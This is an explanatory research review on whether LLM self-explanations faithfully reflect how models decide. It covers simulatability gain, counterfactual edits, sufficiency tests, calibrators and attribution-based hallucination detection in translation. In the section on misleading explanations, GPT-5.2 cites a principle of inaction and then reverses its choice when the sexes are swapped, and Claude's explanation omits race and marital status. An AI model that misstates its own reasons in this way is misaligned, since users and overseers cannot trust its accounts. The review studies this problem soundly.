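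### Measuring the gain

Each trial involves two models. The reference model answers a question and explains its answer. The predictor, another language model, sees the question, the answer and a second question that differs slightly from the first, and guesses how the reference model will answer the second one. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The reference model then answers the second question itself, which shows whether the guesses were right. The score is called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

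NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the shares of correct guesses with and without the explanation. If explanations raise the share from 75% to 82%, they remove 7 of the 25 percentage points of error, so the gain is 0.07 / 0.25 = 28%. A gain of 100% would mean the explanations made every guess correct. A negative gain means the predictor would have done better without them.

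The second question has to be chosen carefully, because editing one concept at a time can produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues tried this on breast cancer records, they got a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. They therefore took both questions from seven existing datasets, using 1,000 pairs from each. Six are tables of facts about people, such as test results or salaries, from which the model makes a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The paired records in these tables differ in at most two features. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The researchers tested 18 reference models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results over five predictors.

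Explanations from all 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and cut their error rate by 11% to 37%. The reduction in errors was smallest for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, and largest for Gemma 3 4B, which is also small. GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, cutting the error rate by 35%. Predictors who had read them were still wrong nearly one time in five, on questions with only two possible answers.

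Part of the benefit came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change too often. When the reference model's answer stayed the same, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly expected a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% with it. Stronger predictors gained less from the explanations. The two strongest improved by about 5 points and the other three by 11 or 12, and Gemini 3 Flash without explanations was about as accurate as Gemma 3 27B with them. How much an explanation helps therefore depends on who reads it. All the readers in this experiment were language models, so it didn't measure how much a doctor would gain.

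For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues also gave predictors the reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. The explanations helped more, even though they averaged 135 words and the traces averaged 722. One likely reason is that the prompt asked the model to include the important factors in its explanation, while a trace contains everything the model considered on the way to its answer.

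### Whether the model knows something about itself

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of which model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models of each family.

| Family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
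|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better for predicting its other answers in every family, and the difference is too consistent to be chance. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there for less than two years, while Claude's emphasized her low salary in an entry-level job, given her age and degree. In the second version of the question, she had a higher degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both answers right when they had each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the researchers swapped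 the explanations.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. They leave open where it comes from. A model might observe its own processing, or it might have learned about its own habits during training. But in the table, between 88% and 95% of the gain remains when a different model writes the explanation. This suggests that the predictors mostly learned how capable models in general treat such cases, and learned only a little that was specific to the model that had answered. That result fits the suspicion that models often describe their decisions correctly only because they decide much as anyone would expect.

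### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call a case highly misleading if all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading the model's explanation. The share of such cases was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The name is a little too strong, because it also covers cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

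In one dilemma given to GPT-5.2, a car can continue into a barrier, killing the two male doctors, male executive and other man inside it, or swerve and kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained, without mentioning sex, that swerving would create a new hazard for people outside the car and that keeping to the current path is generally preferable. When the researchers swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 also appealed to a principle of inaction and abandoned it after the swap. The researchers selected this example, and each model answered each version only once, so chance may partly explain the reversals.

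In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000 in 1994, mainly because of her occupation. When the record described her as black and divorced, the model predicted that she did not. Its original explanation had discussed the pay gap between men and women but had not mentioned race or marital status.

The GPT-5.2 case fits the overlap claim, that unfaithful explanations are a kind of hallucination, better than the Claude case does. GPT-5.2 stated a rule that it did not follow, which is a false statement about itself. Claude's statement about occupation may well have been true but incomplete. Mayne and colleagues describe both kinds of failure but don't count them separately, so their 5% to 15% figure is not an estimate of how often explanations state a false cause.

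In the income data, explanations misled predictors more often than usual when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age, so concealed prejudice doesn't seem to be the usual problem. The moral dilemmas were by far the hardest dataset. The average gain from using explanations was 6% there, compared with 43% on the diabetes data. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30%, meaning that the model's explanations made predictions of its moral choices worse.

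### Asking a model how to change its own answer

A model can also explain an answer by showing what would have changed it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations from ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, using film reviews and sentence pairs from e-SNLI. Each model labeled a text, rewrote it as lightly as possible to flip its own label, and then labeled the new version. For example, a model that had called a film review negative might replace "boring" with "great". The explanation counts as faithful if the model then labels the review positive.

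Larger models' rewrites changed the label much more often. The correlation between model size and this flip rate was 0.87. Each doubling in size was associated with a flip rate about 12 percentage points higher, controlling for dataset, model family and prompt.

However, flip rates measure more than self-knowledge. Any competent reader would call the rewritten review positive, so a model can flip its own label just by understanding film reviews, which larger models do better. Kalyvas and colleagues did not check whether one model's rewrites would flip another model's label equally often. A successful rewrite may also change more than it needs to. If a model lowered the heart patient's age and cholesterol together, its rating would drop, but the doctor could not tell which change caused the drop. The rewrites mostly stayed close to the original texts, which limits this problem but does not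 remove it.

When Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to name the key evidence before editing it, the edits were smaller and more closely matched the passages that human annotators had marked as important. The extra step made the explanations more plausible but less faithful, because the edits flipped the label less often.

Mayne and colleagues found that larger models did not always show a larger gain. In the Qwen 3 family, the gain rose with every increase in size, from 11% at 0.6 billion parameters to 36% at 32 billion. In Gemma 3, it rose from 18% to 37% between the two smallest models and then stayed roughly level. The proprietary models showed no clear trend, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a smaller gain (28%) than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (34%). Giving models more time to reason made little difference.

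The two results can both be right. Kalyvas and colleagues tested only older open models, many of them small, and very small models produce poor explanations on both measures. As models grow past a modest size, they probably keep getting better at writing text that deserves the opposite label, but not much better at producing explanations that show an observer how they decide. Someone who has to rely on the explanation needs the second ability.

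### Whether the explanation is enough

An explanation can help predict a model's other answers even if it leaves out most of what determined the original answer. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) ask in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* whether explanations are sufficient, meaning they contain enough information to account for the output.

Their method has the model produce its own test cases. The model answers a question and explains the answer. It then receives the explanation and writes other inputs that the explanation could fit. Finally, it answers those inputs, and the researchers compare the new answers with the original one. Suppose the model explains the heart patient's rating by saying only that he is 68. It would then invent other 68-year-olds and rate them. If their ratings varied, his age alone could not have determined his rating.

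The inputs have to come from the model because sufficiency depends on which inputs are considered. Nguyen and colleagues proved that if the output can vary among inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation may be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. For example, a model might rate risk as high for every 68-year-old except those with very low cholesterol. "He is 68" would then be a sufficient explanation in a clinic where nobody has very low cholesterol, but not in one where many patients do. Letting the model choose the inputs favours the model, since it can draw on the assumptions it made when it wrote the explanation.

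Even so, the explanations were generally insufficient, and their scores correlated only weakly with model size, accuracy, or the model's uncertainty about its output. This fits the flat trend that Mayne and colleagues found among strong models better than the steep trend in flip rates. The weak correlation with accuracy also counts against the claim that poor explanations predict poor answers.

Explanations may fall short because models mention the wrong factors. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asked models to name the three factors that mattered most, using fixed names so that nobody had to interpret the wording. It then measured how much the output depended on each factor, for instance by keeping one factor, removing the other information that could be changed, and counting how often the output stayed the same. The models' rankings partly agreed with these measurements, but the three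 factors they named were not reliably the three strongest.

### Randomness and sensitivity to wording

Every test in this family compares a model's answers to two or more inputs. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) object in *From Plausible to Actionable* that such comparisons are unreliable for language models. A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a changed answer may not be due to the changed input. Trivial differences, such as a missing comma, can also change an answer. A model can also ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, and removing part of the input then reveals little about how it reached its answer.

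Randomness in a model's answers is a problem for single cases such as the GPT-5.2 dilemma, but a smaller one for averages. An erratic model is harder to predict with or without an explanation. This lowers the gain and cannot by itself create one. Mayne and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by putting the same questions to two models many times. An observer who always knew the most likely answer would have reached a gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the explanations achieved 36% and 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and about a seventh of Gemma's.

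Researchers can reduce the problem further by measuring how often a behaviour occurs instead of looking at one answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) does this for edits to prompts. One question was whether renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" would change how often a model misstated the function's range. An edit counted as effective if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. Because these thresholds are far apart, chance is unlikely to put an edit in the wrong group.

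The reply about wording is weaker. Mayne and colleagues addressed Qwen 3 32B as an assistant, a general professional or a specialist, and the gains were 27%, 30% and 26%, with differences within the margin of error. But they tested only one model on three datasets and did not vary spacing or punctuation. A good control would measure how often the answer changes after harmless changes to the wording. If it changes as often as it does after a change of age, nobody should attribute the different answer to age.

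Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves answer much of the question about models that ignore the input. If a model says that a certain fact decided its answer, but the answer stays the same without that fact, they accept this as evidence that the explanation was unfaithful. They propose judging explanations by whether people can act on them, but they regard faithfulness as a precondition, so it still needs to be measured.

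### Do models with more faithful explanations hallucinate less?

*Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations* (2025) scored a large collection of explanations by whether they drew on the same parts of the input as the answers did. The scores hardly differed between correct and incorrect answers. This is only modest evidence against the prediction claim, because the same study found that the standard score barely distinguishes one explanation from another.

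Mayne and colleagues have more surprising figures. They asked models to state their confidence in each answer, and the explanations helped predictors more when the confidence was high:

| Stated confidence | Improvement in predictors' accuracy | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11.9 points | 57% |
| Medium | 10.2 points | 58% |
| Low | 4.5 points | 68% |

Answers with the least helpful explanations were correct most often, the opposite of what the prediction claim implies. However, the figures combine all models and datasets, and models rarely stated low confidence, so a few models or an easy dataset could have produced the pattern. A wrong answer here is also not necessarily a hallucination. A short patient record often has too little information to determine whether the patient has heart disease, so a model's guess may be reasonable but wrong.

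Comparing whole models requires a separate measure of hallucination. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* puts 6,000 factual questions to each model and lets it decline to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so it shows how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting it. Figures from early 2026 cover 15 of the 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested:

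| Model | NSG | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 37% | 99% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 36% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% | 61% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 42% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 34% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 47% |
| GPT-5 nano | 33% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 18% | 84% |
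| Qwen 3 1.7B | 16% | 96% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 11% | 92% |

The model versions in the two sources match closely but not perfectly. The GPT-5 models have the same reasoning setting in both, but Artificial Analysis lists Qwen 3 1.7B only without reasoning and Gemini 3 Pro only at high and low settings (the table uses the high setting).

Hallucination rates don't tend to rise towards the bottom of the table, as they would if models with more faithful explanations hallucinated less. The rank correlation between gain and hallucination rate is −0.09, where −1 would mean that models with higher gains always had lower hallucination rates. It becomes 0.01 when wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions, which gives models credit for what they know. Gemma 3 4B has the highest gain and also the highest hallucination rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 has by far the lowest hallucination rate, but its gain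 is lower than that of every model except the three smallest.

With 15 models, a correlation of −0.09 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.6 to 0.5. Even that range is too narrow, because models from one family share much of their training and are not independent cases. The result also depends heavily on the three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Without them, the correlation becomes 0.38, which would mean that models with better explanations hallucinate more. A very strong link across these models is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one in either direction is still possible.

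One test also measures how models judge a record in front of them, while the other measures what they do when asked for a fact they don't know. The factual questions, like the one about a birthday, come with no source text, so the comparison cannot test the shared-cause claim. The hallucination rate also depends heavily on whether a developer has trained its models to decline. Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of the questions correctly, more than any other model on the list, but it hardly ever declined to answer the rest. The models compared are also no longer the newest. In a later edition, Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate.

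A fairer test would be to give each model a document, ask questions about it, and score how faithful each explanation is and how well the document supports each claim.

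## GPT-3 answering questions about a passage

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, ran part of such a test. They gave GPT-3 and similar models short passages, asked questions about them, and checked the answers and explanations. They found that when an explanation misstated the passage, the answer was usually wrong, though they did not measure faithfulness. This finding is some of the strongest evidence for the prediction claim that poor explanations signal poor answers, but much of its strength comes from the kind of question they asked.

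### The questions and the ratings

The experiments used three sets of 250 questions. In the synthetic set, every passage consists of eight short sentences about invented people. In one passage, Mary hangs out with Danielle, James hangs out with Thomas, Christopher agrees with Kevin, and Tiffany agrees with Matthew. Danielle and Kevin are students, and Thomas and Matthew are plumbers. The question is who hangs out with a student. The answer is Mary, because she hangs out with Danielle and Danielle is a student. All the passages follow this pattern, so no single fact is enough to answer the question.

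The second set came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. Ye and Durrett added two misleading paragraphs to each question and chose the questions so that InstructGPT got half of them wrong without explanations. The third set was e-SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs.

The four models were OPT, GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002. OPT and GPT-3 were trained only to continue text, while the other two had further training on instructions and human annotations. Each prompt began with between 6 and 32 worked examples, depending on the question set, with explanations placed either before or after the answers. Explanations raised accuracy substantially only for text-davinci-002, which went from 72.0% to 86.9% on the synthetic questions when it explained first. On e-SNLI, explaining first lowered InstructGPT's accuracy from 56.8% to 41.8%.

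Ye and Durrett rated explanations for "factuality", their term for groundedness, and for consistency, which means that the answer follows from the explanation as a human reader would understand it. They used a program to rate the synthetic explanations and rated InstructGPT's HotpotQA explanations by hand. On e-SNLI they rated only consistency, because many of those explanations rely on general knowledge that the sentences don't contain.

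In one synthetic passage, Richard punches Daniel, who is a typist, and James punches Jonathan, who is a tailor. When asked who punches a typist, a GPT-3 model answered James, "Because Jonathan is a typist and James punches Jonathan". This explanation is consistent, since James would be the right answer if Jonathan were a typist, but it is ungrounded because Jonathan is a tailor. A reader without the passage would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

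### How often grounded explanations came with right answers

When InstructGPT answered the synthetic questions first and explained afterwards, 54.8% of its answers were right and 51.6% of its explanations were grounded. In 89.6% of cases, either the answer was right and the explanation was grounded, or the answer was wrong and the explanation was ungrounded.

These three figures are enough to reconstruct the full table. Adding them counts every case once, and counts the cases with a right answer and a grounded explanation two extra times. The share of those cases is therefore

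(0.548 + 0.516 + 0.896 − 1) / 2 = 0.48

or 120 of the 250 questions. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Grounded explanation | Ungrounded explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 120 | 17 |
| Wrong answer | 9 | 104 |

About 93% of the answers with grounded explanations were right (120 of 129), compared with 14% of the others (17 of 121).

The link was much weaker when InstructGPT explained first. Its accuracy was 58.4%, 72.8% of its explanations were grounded, and the ratings agreed in 66.5% of cases. By the same calculation, about 67% of the answers with grounded explanations were right, compared with 35% of those with ungrounded explanations.

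The same calculation works for the other models and for HotpotQA. Each cell gives the share of right answers with grounded explanations, followed by the share with ungrounded ones:

| Model and questions | Answer first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, synthetic | 57% / 9% | 34% / 16% |
| GPT-3, synthetic | 79% / 23% | 61% / 25% |
| InstructGPT, synthetic | 93% / 14% | 67% / 35% |
| text-davinci-002, synthetic | 97% / 8% | 92% / 19% |
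| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | 73% / 12% | 76% / 6% |

Each pair of figures comes from a single set of worked examples, so small differences mean little. But answers were right more often when the explanations were grounded, in all ten settings. Difficulty is also unlikely to explain the results on the synthetic questions, because they all have the same structure.

### Why the link is so strong

On the synthetic questions, the link is partly logical. If an explanation is grounded and consistent, the passage contains both of its facts, and those facts make the answer right. No such pair of facts exists for a wrong answer, so an explanation for one must either include an invented fact, as GPT-3's did with Jonathan the typist, or fail to support the answer. Checking the explanation is therefore almost the same as checking the answer.

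This also accounts for the difference between the two orders. When InstructGPT answered first, 95.2% of its explanations were consistent, so a grounded explanation nearly always meant a right answer. When it explained first, only 64.8% were consistent, so an explanation could be grounded but irrelevant to the question. For example, it could state that Kevin is a student and Christopher agrees with Kevin when the question was who hangs out with a student.

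Ye and Durrett also tried explanations that stated the same two facts in reverse order, starting with who does what to whom. With these, 97.6% of InstructGPT's explanations were consistent even when it explained first, and groundedness matched correctness in 97.2% of cases. Across the models and both orders, the match ranged from 94.8% to 98.4%. However, InstructGPT's average accuracy when explaining first was lower with the reversed style (50.6%) than with the original one (58.5%).

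One published result breaks the logical rule. When OPT answered first, 27.6% of its answers were wrong despite a grounded explanation, but only 18.8% of its explanations were inconsistent. The automatic scoring probably contained some errors.

Explanations do not have to be faithful to be useful in this way. On the synthetic questions, groundedness was most informative when InstructGPT answered first, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. The model might have picked a name for any reason and then written whatever would justify it, in which case the explanation would show that the answer was wrong but not how the model had arrived at it.

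Many practical questions also differ from these because the input does not determine the answer. A doctor who checked an explanation against the heart patient's record would learn whether the model had read the record correctly, but little about whether its rating was right.

The HotpotQA figures follow less from logic, but they depend on how often the model is wrong. When InstructGPT explained before answering, its explanations were ungrounded for 51% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. Because 38% of its answers were wrong, only 6% of the answers with ungrounded explanations were right. If those two rates stayed the same but only 10% of all answers were wrong, that share would rise to about a quarter, and an ungrounded explanation would be a weaker warning, though still a useful one.

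### Using explanations to catch wrong answers

Ye and Durrett used the link to raise InstructGPT's accuracy on the synthetic questions from 52.4% to 74.8% without further training. They took the model's five most probable answers in turn, each with its explanation, and accepted the first whose explanation matched the passage exactly.

Exact matching doesn't work on ordinary text, so for HotpotQA the researchers estimated groundedness from shared words. Each sentence of an explanation is scored by the share of its words that appear in the best-matching paragraph, and the explanation as a whole gets the score of its worst sentence. This measure is crude because a false claim can still share most of its words with the right paragraph. In one case, the manga series "Seito Shokun!" has 24 volumes according to the passage, but InstructGPT wrote that "Seito Shokun!" has 64 chapters, a number it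 could have found in a misleading paragraph about another series. Three of the five words in that claim appear in the right paragraph, and four would have if the model had written 24.

They then trained a calibrator, a small model that adjusts the probabilities of the answers:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here p is the model's original probabilities and v is the explanation's score. The calibrator learns the weights W and b from a few dozen questions with known answers, and the softmax function turns the result into probabilities that add up to 1.

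On HotpotQA, Ye and Durrett wanted to know which questions to leave unanswered. They ranked the answers by confidence and averaged the accuracy over every possible cut-off. The average was 59.6 without explanations, 64.4 when InstructGPT explained before answering, and 68.8 when a calibrator trained on 64 questions also used the explanation score. The last increase came from checking explanations, because rescaling the model's confidence alone would not have changed the ranking.

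On e-SNLI, a calibrator trained on 128 examples raised accuracy from 59.4% to 68.5%. A calibrator that used only the probabilities reached 65.4%, so the explanations added about three points. With 32 examples, they added nothing. The score for each explanation was its overlap with the first sentence, and Ye and Durrett acknowledge that groundedness does not really apply to this task.

### Whether confidence reveals a faithful explanation

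There is not always a passage to check an explanation against. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) asked whether a model's confidence in its explanation could serve as a signal instead. They tested InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 questions from each of five datasets, three of maths word problems and two of commonsense questions.

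Asking the models how confident they were did not help separate good explanations from bad ones, because their stated confidence was almost always close to 100%, with an average of 94.46%.

The alternative was to measure how stable the explanations were. Tanneru and colleagues paraphrased each question ten ways, or sampled five responses to the same question, and compared the resulting explanations with the original. For reasoning traces, they calculated the share of steps across both traces that had an equivalent in the other trace. If three of four steps in one trace and three of five in the other had a match, the agreement would be 6/9, or about 67%.

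For InstructGPT's reasoning traces, more stable explanations went with higher measured faithfulness on four of the five datasets. The researchers measured faithfulness by cutting traces short and checking whether the model still reached the same answer, which addresses only the causal question of whether the answer depends on the trace. They also had only one faithfulness score per dataset, so the trend is based on a few data points and cannot be used to identify which individual explanations to trust.

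They found a similar trend for explanations that list the most important words in a question. Here they measured faithfulness by replacing those words with synonyms and checking whether the new explanation listed the synonyms in the same positions. This is very close to measuring stability under paraphrase, so some correlation was almost inevitable.

Tanneru and colleagues also report that right answers had more stable explanations than wrong ones, which would support the prediction claim. Their significance tests give the finding limited support, since only four of 20 comparisons on GPT-3.5 and InstructGPT were significant at the 5% level, all for InstructGPT on maths problems.

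Stated confidence has become more informative since then. In the data from Mayne and colleagues, all eight GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models gave more helpful explanations when they stated high rather than medium confidence. For Claude Opus 4.5, the explanations improved predictors' accuracy by 16.8 points at high confidence and 8.9 at medium. The smaller open models showed no consistent pattern.

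### Later tests of the same signal

Both studies used models that are out of date, and newer models would probably make too few mistakes on the synthetic passages for anyone to measure the link. Later researchers have tested the link with other models and harder questions.

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained two small models, with 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, to answer questions about passages after naming the type of question and the relevant facts. Some of the questions came from bAbI, the collection that had inspired Ye and Durrett's synthetic set. On bAbI, both models answered 94% of the questions correctly but picked out the right facts only 25% of the time, so most of their correct answers came with bad explanations. Picking out the right facts is a stricter standard than groundedness, because an explanation that cites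 a real but irrelevant fact fails. The models had also trained on thousands of examples, and may have learned to answer without using the facts they cited.

Whether a right answer comes with a valid reasoning trace also depends on how familiar the problem is. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on artificial maths problems in which a program can check every step. On problems as long as those in training, right answers and valid traces nearly always went together. On the longest problems, 31.6% of the right answers had invalid traces. More than half of those traces had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, an error a casual reader could easily miss.

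The link between sound reasoning and right answers can still be strong in recent frontier models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 130 solutions without a reasoning error reached the right answer, compared with 24 of the 107 (22%) that contained one. Much of this link again follows from logic, since sound steps from true premises cannot lead to a wrong answer. Finding the errors also took physicists and other AI models, so this check requires far more effort than matching names in a passage. In chemistry models, the link is much weaker.

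Other researchers have built more elaborate successors to the 2022 calibrators. *Cycles of Thought* (2024) samples several explanations, weights them by how well they fit the question, and calculates how strongly they support each answer. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) introduced RACE in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*. It combines how well the sampled answers agree, how well the sampled reasoning traces agree, and how well the traces fit the answers. RACE outperformed the earlier detectors the researchers compared it with.

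High scores do not prove that such detectors evaluate the reasoning, though. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) either replaced the final answer with the correct one or deleted the steps that announced it, leaving the rest of the reasoning unchanged. A detector that evaluated the reasoning should have performed about as well as before, but the performance of several changed considerably because they had been relying on the answer itself. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) found that reasoning traces can sometimes even obscure signs of a hallucinated answer.

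These studies score whether reasoning is sound, grounded or stable, but Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness itself in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* They asked models whether two database records described the same thing and which parts of the records had mattered most, then masked those parts to see how much the models' performance dropped. The explanations from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Llama 3.1 were significantly less faithful than rankings computed by repeatedly changing the records and observing the answers. The comparison covers all the explanations together, so it doesn't show whether the less faithful ones came with wrong answers.

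## Translation and document-based answers: how much the output draws on its source

The shared-cause claim is that unfaithful explanations and hallucinations both come from relying too little on the input. Most of the evidence for it is from attributions, which are calculations of how much each part of the input contributed to the output and don't depend on anything the model writes about itself. Studies using attributions have linked several kinds of hallucination to models using the input too little or relying on the wrong parts of it. But most of these studies are of translations, which come without explanations, so they can support only the part of the claim about hallucinations.

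### Dividing a prediction between source and prefix

A translation model writes roughly one word at a time. Each new word depends on the source sentence and on the prefix, the part of the translation already written. Translation researchers use "hallucination" for output that has little or nothing to do with the source, which is an extreme lack of groundedness. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that translates a sentence about a marvellous view from the window as "The staff were very friendly and helpful". That sentence could come from any hotel review, which suggests that the model ignored the source and wrote what usually appears in such reviews.

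Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, worked out how to measure this. Their method starts with the model's score for the word it predicts and passes that score back through the network, layer by layer. Each unit hands its share of the score to the units that fed it, in proportion to the positive signals they sent:

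R(i←j) = R(j) · z⁺(i,j) / Σ z⁺(k,j)

R(j) is the share held by unit j, and z⁺(i,j) is the signal it received from unit i, with negative signals set to zero. The sum runs over all units k that feed unit j. For example, a unit with a share of 0.6 that received signals of 3, 1 and −2 passes back 0.45 to the first sender, 0.15 to the second and nothing to the third. The total stays the same as shares are passed back, so for every word in the translation, the contributions of source and prefix add up to 1.

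The first word of a translation draws entirely on the source because the model has not written anything yet. After that, the source's share of the influence declines, even in good translations, as the model has more of its own text to stay consistent with.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, developed another method, ALTI+, to analyse individual predictions. It uses the fact that the output of an attention layer, the part of the network that combines information from different words, is a sum of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each input. The closer an input's vector v is to the total y, the more that input contributed:

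contribution of v = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − v‖), divided by the sum of this quantity over all inputs

Here ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in y. If y is (4, 2), the sum of (3, 1) and (1, 1), then the first vector scores 6 − 2 = 4 and the second scores 6 − 4 = 2, so they contributed 67% and 33%. Multiplying these contributions through all the layers gives the contribution of each word in the source and the prefix.

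An attribution is itself an explanation of what the model did, so it can also be unfaithful. Voita and colleagues counted only positive signals partly because the alternative produced patterns that did not look reasonable to them, which is a judgment of plausibility. ALTI+ stops just before the model turns its internal values into word probabilities, so it measures what went into those values but does not show why the model chose one word over another.

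### Low source contribution as a warning sign

Voita and colleagues gave an English-French model prefixes from unrelated sentences to see what happens when a translation stops depending on its source. The source's contribution dropped sharply at every position, even when the prefix was only one word long. Ferrando and colleagues inserted a marker for an unknown word into the prefix and kept the cases where a decent translation turned into one that shared almost nothing with the reference. In these cases, the German-English model made little use of the source.

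Both experiments damaged the prefix, so they show how a model reacts to a strange prefix but not necessarily why it hallucinates in normal use. Dale and colleagues studied hallucinations that had occurred naturally. They used 3,415 German-English translations that other researchers had picked out of 1.8 million as likely to be bad. Professional annotators had labelled 323 of them as hallucinations and 1,044 as having less serious errors. Dale and colleagues used ALTI+ to compute the source's contribution to each word, averaged it over the translation and treated a low average as a warning of hallucination.

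The table compares this detector with two others. One uses the probability that the translation model gave to its own translation, previously the best signal available. The other uses LaBSE, a separate model that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. The AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspect than a randomly chosen translation that isn't one, so guessing would give 50%. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

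| Detector | All hallucinations: AUC | All: precision | Fully detached: AUC | Fully detached: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation probability | 83.0% | 13.9% | 93.5% | 31.0% |
| Source contribution | 84.9% | 12.5% | 98.7% | 67.4% |
| LaBSE | 91.7% | 25.9% | 98.5% | 70.3% |

Source contribution was excellent at finding fully detached hallucinations, in which nothing in the translation matches the source. For hallucinations overall, it was not clearly better than the translation's probability. A precision of 12.5% is barely better than the 9.5% expected from flagging translations at random, since 9.5% of the collection were hallucinations. Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging is the cause, because a few invented words hardly lower the average of an otherwise sound translation. Some partial hallucinations had scores like those of full ones, while others looked like ordinary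 errors.

Precision would also be much lower in everyday use. Hallucinations are far rarer there than in a collection of suspicious translations, so a detector would raise many more false alarms for each hallucination it caught.

Dale and colleagues then used the same measure to replace bad translations. For each source sentence, the model produced ten alternatives, with random parts of the network switched off to make them differ, and the researchers picked the one with the highest source contribution. On 200 sentences, most of which had been badly translated, this raised the share of correct translations from 20% to 49% and cut hallucinations by a factor of about 2.5 to 3. However, picking the alternative using LaBSE, which doesn't use attributions, gave 56% correct translations and slightly fewer hallucinations. Much of the improvement may come from giving the model more attempts at sentences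 it had got wrong.

### Hallucinations that draw heavily on the source

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, found a result that is hard to reconcile with the idea that models hallucinate because they rely too little on the source. They slightly damaged English sentences that a model had translated well into Chinese, by misspelling or capitalizing words or inserting a word at the start. In 2,200 cases, this turned a good translation into a hallucination. For example, after a few misspellings, a sentence about Republicans abroad not holding an election became one about administrators' right to delete comments.

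Xu and colleagues found that the source contributed slightly more to hallucinated translations than to good ones, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the opposite of what we would expect if hallucination were a matter of ignoring the source. They used the same attribution method as Voita and colleagues, so the method can't explain the difference between the two studies' results.

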